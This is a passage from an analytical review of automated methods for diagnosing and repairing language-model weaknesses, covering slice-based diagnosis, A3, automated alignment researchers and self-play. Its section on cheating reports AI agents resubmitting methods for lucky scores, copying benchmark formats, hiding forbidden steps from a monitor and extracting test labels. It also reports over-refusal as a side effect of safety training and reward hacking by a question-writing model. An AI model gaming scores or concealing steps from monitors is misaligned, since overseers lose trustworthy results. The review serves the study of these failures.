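Two language models labelled each item independently, and people settled the disagreements. For mathematics, this gave Li and colleagues 9,304 items from three benchmarks, each labelled with the operations in its shortest sufficient solution. The table shows some of the error rates for the model they wanted to improve. Items in every row except the first may also require other operations.

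| Operations required | Items | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and nothing else | 388 | 25.5% |
| Arithmetic | 8,858 | 50.9% |
| Keeping track of constraints | 1,685 | 75.6% |
| Arithmetic and multi-step reasoning | 5,074 | 59.5% |
| Arithmetic and symbolic manipulation | 2,669 | 62.1% |
| Arithmetic, multi-step reasoning and symbolic manipulation | 1,616 | 74.6% |

The model gets three-quarters of the items right when they require only arithmetic, but it struggles when it has to combine arithmetic with other operations. The training data should therefore contain problems that combine them. A developer who saw only the second row might order a large batch of arithmetic drills instead.

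Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether three operations together cause more trouble than the pairs would suggest. For a main operation *u* and a companion *o*, they calculate the relative change in accuracy

$$r(u,o) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(u,o) - \mathrm{Acc}(u)}{\mathrm{Acc}(u)},$$

and do the same for a triple. The "composition effect" is the part of the triple's drop that the two pairs do not account for:

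$$C(u;o_1,o_2) = r(u,o_1,o_2) - \big(r(u,o_1) + r(u,o_2)\big).$$

The last three rows of the table concern arithmetic items, on which accuracy is 49.1%. Accuracy falls by 17.5% in relative terms when multi-step reasoning is also needed, by 22.8% with symbolic manipulation, and by 48.4% with both. The two separate drops add up to 40.3%, so *C* is −8.0, meaning the three skills together are somewhat harder than expected. The largest effects involved counting. When a problem combined counting with setting up equations and comparing quantities, *C* reached −42.7.

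Neither measure proves that the combination causes the failures. Problems that need more operations also tend to come from harder competitions, contain larger numbers and have longer solutions, and any of these could lower accuracy. The formula is also limited when arithmetic is the main operation. Constraint tracking lowers accuracy on arithmetic items by 51.3%, and handling exceptional cases lowers it by 50.6%. These drops add up to more than 100%, the most that a triple can lower accuracy, so *C* cannot be negative even if the model fails every problem that combines all three operations.

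### How fine can a diagnosis be?

Narrower slices describe a weakness more precisely, but each contains fewer items. Suppose a student fails 4 of the 20 items in a slice, an observed failure rate of 20%. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 8% to 42%, so the student could be good or poor at this skill. Estimating a 20% failure rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 items.

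The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of slices tested. Suppose a student has no particular weaknesses and fails 20% of items of every kind. A developer tests it on 100 slices of 20 items each and flags every slice with 8 or more failures, which is at least twice the average. Each slice has a 3.2% chance of reaching that mark by luck, so about three of the 100 will look like serious weaknesses, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. The number of slices grows quickly when operations are combined in pairs and triples. The labels that Li and colleagues use include 19 operations, which allow 171 pairs and 969 triples, although many of these never occur in mathematics.

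A false weakness wastes training data. It can also make the loop look successful, because its failure rate will probably return to about 20% on the next test whatever the training did. A similar effect may explain part of AutoDetect's apparent progress. Cheng and colleagues report failure rates before and after the iterated training for the five categories that had been worst. The rate for role-playing scenarios fell from 64.4% to 32.2%, too large a drop to be luck alone. The rate for text formatting fell from 65.6% to 57.8%. The percentages fit a test of 90 questions per category. If that was the test size, text formatting went from 59 failures to 52, a drop that chance could easily explain.

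The remedy is to treat the weaknesses found by the first test as candidates and check each one on new items before training. In the example with 100 slices, a false weakness has a 3.2% chance of producing at least 8 failures again on 20 new items, so the three false alarms would nearly always disappear. A slice with a true failure rate of 60% would be confirmed 98% of the time. A model that writes questions has an advantage over a fixed benchmark here because it can produce another 20 or 200 items for any slice. The new items should not come from a search that builds on earlier failures, because such a search raises the failure rate by design and often produces similar questions.

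### From slices to training data

Li and colleagues deal with small samples in the score that decides which weaknesses to train on. For a combination of operations *F* that occurs in *n* items, the score is

$$\mathrm{Weak}(F) = \log(1+n)\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+50}}\;\big(A_{\text{raw}} + A_{\text{pair}} + A_{\text{comp}}\big).$$

The first term in the bracket is how far the combination's error rate exceeds the average. The second applies to pairs and measures how much one operation lowers accuracy on the other. The third applies to triples and measures a negative composition effect. The factor in front of the bracket gives less weight to results based on few items, so the same weakness scores about three times as high with 1,000 items as with 30. Triples with fewer than 30 items are excluded.

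These rules remove the least reliable slices, but an error rate measured on 30 items is still imprecise. If a student fails 15 of them, the 95% interval runs from 33% to 67%. The rules also don't correct for the number of combinations compared, so a list of the 30 highest-scoring triples is likely to favour those whose error rate was high partly by luck.

Li and colleagues then selected training data from a pool of synthetic exercises with solutions, labelled by the same operations as the test items. Each exercise got the score of the largest weak combination it contained. If several tied for largest, it got the highest of their scores. Exercises with higher scores were more likely to be selected, and none could appear more than twice. Exercises that matched no diagnosed weakness were used only if the matching ones ran out.

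They tested the result on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year and was not used in the diagnosis. With 128 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved 2 of the problems from 2025 and none from 2026. After the targeted training it solved 8 from each year, and its general performance stayed about the same. The improvement on a separate, harder test suggests that the model learned more than the style of the diagnostic benchmarks. But the starting model had not trained on any of these exercises, so the gain combines the effects of targeting and extra mathematics practice. Separating them would require a comparison with training on a random selection of exercises of the same size.

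The repair of the missing end-of-text marker is a cleaner experiment, because Li and colleagues changed nothing else. They then re-examined the slices. Among 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the faulty model's response began with the right answer 69.3% of the time, but the scoring program accepted only 37% of those responses because the rest ran on. After the repair, the share that began with the right answer was still 69.3%, and the program accepted 99.7% of them. The repair had taught the model to stop but had hardly changed its ability to find the answers. A developer who saw only the total score could easily have concluded that the model had learned to reason better.

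### A catalogue of weaknesses

Li and colleagues' slices depend on labels they fixed in advance. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) instead let the examiner revise its list of weaknesses as it goes. Their student is a 460-million-parameter model that answers questions about images and is small enough to run on a phone. A much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, serves as examiner and judge and later writes much of the training data.

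Each round begins with 21 images. The sampling rule favours image collections on which the student recently failed, but reserves a fixed 35% share for exploring all collections. For each image, the examiner reads a reference question and answer and the current catalogue of weaknesses, then writes up to four new questions that target those weaknesses. The student answers, and the judge grades the answers with the image in view. At the end of the round, the large model reads the 40 most recent failures and rewrites the catalogue, merging entries, adding new ones and rating how serious each is. A program uses the log to count the failures behind each entry, so the counts do not depend on the model's summary.

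The researchers started the catalogue with 13 weaknesses, which they found by comparing the student's errors with those of other models of about the same size. A weakness is a promising target if a competitor succeeds where the student fails, because a model this small can evidently learn the skill. When every small model fails, size may be the obstacle.

Over 300 rounds, the judge graded 17,811 answers and marked 78.3% of them as failures or partial failures. As with AutoDetect, this rate applies to questions chosen to be difficult. The examiner made the original entries more specific, for example by replacing "Misreads prices, times, codes" with a list of particular confusions, such as reading "35%" as "39". It also added 24 new entries covering seven categories missing from the researchers' list, including inventing objects that are not in the image and producing gibberish in response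 to simple arithmetic.

All 24 new entries appeared by round 51, and the next 10,872 graded answers added none. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that a few dozen rounds are enough for a stable diagnosis. That may be true for this examiner, but a catalogue can also stop growing because the examiner has stopped producing new kinds of question. This one had to place every failure under one of 19 fixed labels, and it kept returning to weaknesses it had already listed. One of the original 13 entries, on geometry and multi-step mathematics, never received a targeted question. Hashmi and colleagues say the evidence did not support this weakness, but without targeted questions there was little evidence either way. They acknowledge that the catalogue will omit any failure the larger model cannot recognise.

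To turn the catalogue into data, they first had the student answer every item in their existing training pool and kept those it got wrong where the recorded answer was reliable. They used these items to decide what to repair and the catalogue to guide what kind of exercise to write. The large model then produced explanations, rewordings and harder questions. For explanations and rewordings it had to keep the recorded answer, which protects against many of the wrong answer keys that AutoDetect let through. It could write a new question only if the image fully determined the answer. It then had to answer each item again from the image alone and reach the same result repeatedly, which removes careless errors but not errors the model makes consistently.

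The researchers grouped the weaknesses into six areas, trained a separate copy of the student on each, and merged the six copies into one model. They also trained copies on random datasets of the same size. The table compares the average benchmark scores of the best copy of each kind and the student before this stage.

| Area | Before | Random data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and text in images | 70.9 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
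| Visual perception | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 51.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Following instructions and reliability | 65.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 |

Hashmi and colleagues emphasise that targeted data did better than random data in all four areas. But compared with no further training, it clearly helped only with reading documents and text. Even there, part of the advantage may come from the large model's explanations rather than from the choice of weaknesses.

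Training based on the catalogue also made a modest contribution to the whole project. The student's average over 17 benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3. Broad training, before any diagnosis, added 5.1 of those 7.4 points. A second stage, aimed at skills that phone users need, added 1.3, and the catalogue-based training, including the merger, added the remaining 1.0. For a small model with obvious gaps in its training, ordinary data produced most of the improvement.

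Diagnosis made a larger difference to a failure that the 17 benchmarks did not measure. Small models sometimes fall into "doom loops", repeating a phrase or line until they reach the length limit. On a separate test of 395 prompts that call for long answers, the original model looped 4 times. After the broad and targeted training it looped 17 times, although its benchmark average had risen at every stage.

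To fix the looping, the researchers had the student answer the same prompt several times and paired an answer that ended properly with one that looped. They then trained the student to prefer the first, mixing in earlier material so that it would keep its other skills. Loops fell from 17 to 1, and the benchmark average stayed at 62.3. In this case the student could supply the good answers itself, because it already finished properly some of the time and a simple repetition detector could tell those answers from the loops.

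## Can such a loop repair sycophancy, deception and other alignment failures?

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers do not want and that the model can avoid. For example, a sycophantic model may know the right answer but give it up when the user disagrees. Such a model already behaves well some of the time, as did the student whose looping answers Hashmi and colleagues repaired, so training can build on that good behaviour.

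Grading is harder, though, because a judge is usually needed to decide whether a model has flattered or deceived someone. Training can also go too far. A student that learns never to give way to users will defend its mistakes when users correctly point them out.

### A3: starting from one bad example

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an "Automated Alignment Agent" that they built in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The agent needs only one example of the behaviour it is meant to fix.

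A3 first works out how far the problem extends. A model analyses the example and forms a hypothesis about what category of queries should provoke the same behaviour. Each later hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation. For every hypothesis, A3 uses Bloom to write 20 harmful queries, then replaces the harmful elements to make 20 harmless counterparts.

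To guide its next hypothesis, the agent sees example queries from all the earlier ones, along with the student's failure rate on the harmful queries and its false positive rate, the share of harmless queries on which the student is wrongly defensive. Zhang and colleagues ran ten rounds for each problem, with five or six hypotheses per round, for a total of 50 to 60 hypotheses and 1,000 to 1,200 queries of each kind.

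They tried to repair sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). The harmless queries for sycophancy are conversations where the user correctly points out that the assistant's first answer was wrong, so the student should change its answer. For political bias, they are factual or apolitical questions that the student should answer without hedging. For jailbreaks, they are safe questions that resemble the attacks.

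A3 then splits the material into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses different hypotheses, which the agent may choose because they are unusually complicated or unlike the rest.

The student was Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. A3 fine-tuned it with a low-rank adapter on a mixture of harmful queries, harmless queries and ordinary instructions. The answers to the ordinary instructions were generated by the student before the repair began, to help preserve its original behavior. The agent made 30 attempts, using the results of each to adjust the learning rate, the size of the adapter, the share of ordinary data and the weight of each hypothesis.

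### How well A3's repairs worked

Zhang and colleagues wanted a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, with as few false positives as possible. On the final sycophancy test, the student failed 5.3% of the harmful queries and was wrongly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless ones. This narrowly misses the target, but the test used only a tenth of the material, with about 100 harmful queries, so the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 12%. The failure rate was much higher, at 35%, when the agent left the student's weights unchanged and put 20 well-chosen examples in its prompt instead.

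The student did much worse on a sycophancy benchmark that A3 had not written. Its rate of sycophantic answers fell from 68% to 42%, still more than eight times the 5% target. This may be partly because A3's training data consisted mainly of conversations where a user rejects a correct factual answer, and a model can be sycophantic in other ways, such as praising poor work. On an outside benchmark of political neutrality, the student's score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%.

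The model's scores on two capability benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, fell by at most half a percentage point. But each score has a margin of error of more than two points, so these tests could not reliably detect a loss of 1%.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Its instructions stated whether each query was harmful and what a good response would look like, which made grading easier. Zhang and colleagues report that the repaired student did better on these tests than other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any bias towards Sonnet 4.5, which is closely related to the judge, would have made the student look worse by comparison. But the student had the advantage of training on queries from the same generator as the test queries, and A3 had chosen its settings using the same judge's grades.

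To test whether the adaptive search was worthwhile, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the jailbreak problem. They used Bloom to write ten times as many queries as they needed, kept the 10% that provoked the worst responses, rewrote those responses and trained the student on them. The student had a failure rate of 19% on the validation queries and 12.7% on the final test, with false positive rates of 8.3% and 0.9%. It missed the 5% target on both sets. The researchers attribute A3's advantage to its adaptive choice of queries and its control over the training mixture, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed. A developer might get much of the benefit by keeping Bloom's original queries and tuning the mixture more carefully.

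The method also worked less well on another student. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B Instruct lost its general abilities easily, and training it with settings that suited Qwen cut its MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by making 85% of the training data ordinary instructions, which left little data for the repair. Llama's sycophancy failure rate fell by only just over two percentage points and its false positive rate by about six. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety data into a model's general training instead of adding it afterwards.

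Results from outside Anthropic also vary. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models try to prove false mathematical statements. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on data drawn from about 15,000 problems, most of it aimed at sycophancy, lowered the sycophancy rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The fine-tuned model noticed false premises more often but frequently failed to work out the correct problem, so part of this weakness is a lack of mathematical ability. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, 2026) reports a larger effect for AI agents, with an average safety improvement of 45% across four open models after training with an automated risk simulator.

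### Ten failures and existing benchmarks

A3's agent could choose the data and the settings but not the training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents design the method as well. Their "automated alignment researchers" are copies of Claude Opus 4.8 that read the literature, propose a training method, write the code and try again after seeing the score.

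In the main experiments, the agents tried to raise the students' scores on existing public benchmarks, three to five for each alignment failure. No examiner wrote new items. The loop is closed because each score influences the next attempt, but these experiments show how well a model can repair a weakness that a test already measures, not how well it can find one.

Five agents worked on each failure at the same time, sharing their results and code. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the student's score on each, but never saw the test questions.

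For each benchmark *b*, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the untrained student's score and a perfect score of 1 the method closes:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these values, so an agent cannot do well by repairing only the easiest part of a problem. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If the method makes no progress on any one benchmark, the score is zero.

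The students were open models with two to seven billion parameters. The table gives the best score for each failure among methods that passed a check on general capability.

| Alignment failure | What the student does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it takes to be false | 82% |
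| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
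| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

These results are favourable cases because Chen and colleagues chose the student with the most room to improve for each failure, and each result is the best of many noisy attempts, usually more than 150. Sycophancy was again hard to repair. The best method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback but only 33% on one about personal conflicts, where the user wants to hear that they were in the right.

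### Did the students lose other abilities?

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the student's score on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or IFEval (following instructions). They counted a drop as significant only if the trained student's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained student's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass.

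All ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was large enough to count, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The training almost certainly made the students somewhat worse at following instructions. The reward-hacking repair also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "Reliably" from the title and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

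### Did the repairs carry over to other tests?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues stored one benchmark where the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. The leading method beat the untrained student on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. In every case, a method chosen from the leaders also improved a larger model with up to 4.7 times as many parameters.

By design, each hidden benchmark tests the same underlying problem as a visible one in a new setting. For power seeking, the new setting is just a different set of games from the same benchmark. A student that stops lying under pressure might still lie when instructed to, which Chen and colleagues regard as a separate problem.

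Chen and colleagues also tested how much the agents' success depended on having several benchmarks. When a team working on prompt injection could see only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second from the usual set, and it made the student worse on a third (−11.9%). The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark that was hidden in the main experiment, so testing on that benchmark alone would have made this narrow repair look general.

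Petri provided a more open-ended test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held conversations of one, three or five turns with the students and graded the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The repaired students did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

The size of the improvement varied, however. The method chosen for prompt injection lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the best possible score and similar to the 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, the score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the best method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The Petri and benchmark scales are not directly comparable, but a student with a Petri score of 5.7 still deceives people fairly often or fairly badly.

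Under Petri, a method from the middle of the ranking did as well as the chosen one for deception and almost as well for prompt injection. Chen and colleagues suggest that small students may have little room for further improvement, or that the benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure, which is too few to tell.

### What the agents changed in the students

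The rules did not let the agents train a student on the agents' own answers or on those of any larger model. About three-quarters of the 1,601 methods they proposed used answers from the student itself.

In the best method for reducing deception, the student, Gemma-2-2B, first answers neutral questions. It then faces similar questions under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for a convenient falsehood, and is trained to give the same answers as before. In other examples, a passage contains a false statement, such as the wrong capital for a country, and the student learns to correct it before continuing.

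On its own, this training might teach the student to contradict whatever it reads. The method therefore pairs each false statement with a true one in the same context and trains the student to accept the true one. The two examples differ only in whether the statement is true, so the student has to pay attention to that difference. More than half of the agents' methods used such matched pairs, and A3's harmless queries have a similar purpose.

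Chen and colleagues tested whether the data or the training method mattered more for sycophancy by repeating the search with different restrictions on what the agents could do.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
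| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the student to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to each possible next word. Matching these probabilities gives the student more information than a single written answer, because it also learns how likely the alternatives should be. The copy can, for example, read the question without the user's pressure while the student reads it with that pressure. The unrestricted agents often made the copy less sycophantic by adjusting its internal activity.

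Each row is a single run on one student, so the difference between the first two means little. But the larger gap suggests that better data alone may not repair a failure if the training method makes poor use of it. A3 relied on supervised fine-tuning, which may be another reason its student remained sycophantic on the outside benchmark. Larger training sets did not generally help the agents either. For seven of the ten failures, the number of training examples was almost unrelated to the score.

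### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

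The agents made about 150 attempts, while the human researchers could not see a score and try again. Because the score is a geometric mean, an otherwise good idea scores zero if it leaves one benchmark unchanged, and the researchers had no chance to discover and fix this. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison of humans and agents, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

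How large the agents' advantage over humans looks depends on which figures are compared. On deception, Anthropic compares an average of 85% for the agents' best methods over several runs with an average of 20% for six human ideas. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Those two methods were similar, since both trained the student to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure.

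Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. Both groups began by reading the same published research, so this result does not mean that human ideas were useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach that researchers had published in 2023. The agents mostly added the ability to try many variations cheaply. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

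### Cheating by the agents

An agent that receives a score can try to raise it without repairing the student. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran and reject any method that used benchmark data or a larger model's answers. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's written description. After the runs, a third monitor searched the agents' records, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases in full.

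This process flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none became the method that Chen and colleagues reported.

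The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitors caught. Nobody planted known cases of cheating to measure how many the monitors would miss, and the main reviewer was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. In other work, Anthropic found that Claude had extracted test labels from a remote service. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

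### False positives as the price of safety

A student can lower its failure rate by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. How much this matters depends on how often each kind of request occurs. If harmless requests that resemble attacks were 100 times as common as real attacks, a student that let through 5% of the attacks and refused 1% of the harmless requests would refuse 20 harmless requests for every attack it let through.

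When Chen and colleagues gave agents a single jailbreak benchmark, some of the resulting methods made the student refuse too many harmless requests. On one such benchmark, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43.1%. In the worst case, the student answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

The same thing happened in two longer experiments on larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. This time the agents' target was a Petri audit, in which a model writes the test conversations. Twelve agents worked on each student for a week, and the audit graded 548 adversarial conversations after every attempt. It covered ten kinds of harm, some of which differed from the original ten failures. The score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed on the harms that improved, multiplied by the share of the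 ten harms that improved.

The best accepted method scored 21.6% on the smaller student and 38.7% on the larger one. Some attempts scored higher, but they all failed the refusal check. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for the smaller student and 84 of the 90 for the larger one. The table compares two methods for the smaller student.

| Type of harm | Gap closed by best accepted method | Gap closed by highest-scoring rejected method |
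|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful activities | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

Repairing one kind of harm seldom made another significantly worse. The main conflict was between overall safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues think the accepted scores could be improved, since a longer search might find methods that increase safety without causing more refusals.

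Their check probably underestimates how often the model needlessly refuses ordinary users. The judge rated excessive refusal in the same adversarial conversations it used to rate safety, where caution is often justified, rather than on a separate set of everyday requests. A3's matched harmless queries are a more direct test, because the model should help with every one.

### Can a weaker Claude model align a stronger one?

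In the experiments above, a powerful model repaired much weaker ones. AI developers may eventually need weaker models to repair stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus scored 158, so Opus was only slightly stronger.

The early version had already received some supervised training, including on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. The target was again a Petri audit. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the student more likely to notice that it was being tested.

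Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had around 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had received the full alignment training, closed 72%.

That comparison favours Sonnet 5's dataset. Sonnet 5 had more than 50 chances to improve its score on this audit, and Chen and colleagues report no separate test of the winner. Anthropic's usual training is meant to produce good behaviour in far more situations than the audit covers. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

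They also do not say which models conducted and judged this audit or the audits of the two larger open models. They name Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles only for the audits of the students in the main experiments and their larger counterparts. If they used a Claude model for this audit too, then one Claude model wrote the training data, another was trained on it, and a third judged whether the training had worked.

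Anthropic says the dataset is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If this refers to the number of examples, production training used more than 30 million. But production training had to do more than repair ten failures, so the ratio does not show how much of it a developer could leave out. Chen and colleagues also compare the dataset with those of two published projects, Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat, which used about 125 and 580 times as many examples.

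In Anthropic's earlier study, *automated alignment researchers*, Claude agents ran small experiments to find ways to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. The Opus experiment is more encouraging, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that usually follows early training.

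### Failures that nobody has described

A3 needs an example of the bad behaviour, and the agents in the later study need a way to measure it, so neither can start with a failure that nobody has noticed. Some failures are too rare to appear in a few hundred conversations, and others may have been too minor in older models for anyone to write a benchmark. Anthropic also notes that the ten failures are narrower than those that matter in production. Political bias, for example, was one of A3's three targets but is not among the ten.

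Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's likely new failures from how earlier models went wrong. They also propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, much as A3 expands a single example into dozens of hypotheses. In the technical report on its earlier study, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

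## Can a model examine and train itself without a stronger teacher?

A3 and Anthropic's automated researchers mostly used strong models to repair weaker ones. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use. One alternative is *self-play*, in which copies of one model act as examiner and student and both learn from the results. In experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, self-play has raised test scores. But the gains usually stop after a few rounds unless something outside the pair helps decide which answers are right.

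Self-play is best known for its success in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Those rules determine who wins, but no such rules exist for the questions a language model writes for itself, so the developer needs another way to decide which answers are right and which questions are worth asking.

### Rewarding the examiner for difficulty

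These loops use reinforcement learning. The student attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that question. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none scores above the average, and the student learns nothing from that question. The examiner should therefore write questions that the student gets right only some of the time.

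A simple reward for this is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the observed solve rate. Suppose the student has a true chance *p* of solving a question and makes *G* independent attempts. The average of *s* is then *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*G*, so the examiner can expect

$$E[s(1-s)] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{G}\right) = p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right).$$

The expected reward is highest at *p* = 0.5, whatever the number of attempts. With eight attempts, it is 0.22 for a question the student solves half the time and 0.08 for one the student solves 10% or 90% of the time.

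This reward is flawed because a badly written question can also have a solve rate near one half. For example, some people would answer "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?" with three and others with four. If the student gives each answer half the time, its solve rate is 50% whichever answer is in the key. The examiner then earns the maximum reward, just as it would for a clear question that is hard enough for the student to solve only half the time.

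Over time, the reward may even favour unclear questions. When the student learns a skill, new questions on it become easy, and at a 90% solve rate they earn the examiner only 36% of the maximum reward. But a new ambiguous question still splits the student's answers, because practice on earlier ones doesn't show which meaning the examiner used.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts the examiner and the student from the same model and uses no outside questions or answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes its rewards. The student answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes a *pseudo-label*, an answer key that a model produces with no outside check. The student earns a reward for matching the pseudo-label. The examiner's reward is 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, which also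 peaks when *s* is one half, minus a penalty for repetitive questions.

Because the key comes from a vote, *s* measures how consistent the student's answers are. The vote becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. The table extends the earlier example of two possible answers and nine attempts.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
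| 80% | 98% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |

The examiner gets the most reward for questions like those in the last row, so the answer keys become less accurate as the examiner improves. Accuracy falls faster when the student keeps making the same mistake than when its wrong answers are scattered, as they often are in mathematics. A right answer that the student gives 40% of the time will usually win the vote if no wrong answer exceeds 10%.

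The questions can deteriorate too. When Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero, a measure of the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. They regard this as reward hacking, since the examiner was using wordiness to make its questions harder.

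R-Zero still improved its students in Yu and colleagues' tests. The average score over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 41.9 to 48.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 49.9 to 53.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Both are Alibaba models that have been trained only to continue text. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's scores peaked in the second round and then declined.

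The size of the improvement depends heavily on how researchers test the untrained model. Yu's team, Chu's team and *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) all tested R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table gives their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems.

| Who tested the model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after R-Zero | GSM8K before | GSM8K after R-Zero |
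|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, WIST | 57.0 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 91.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | 68.2 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| Chu and colleagues | 75.6 | 77.8 | 87.0 | 92.3 |

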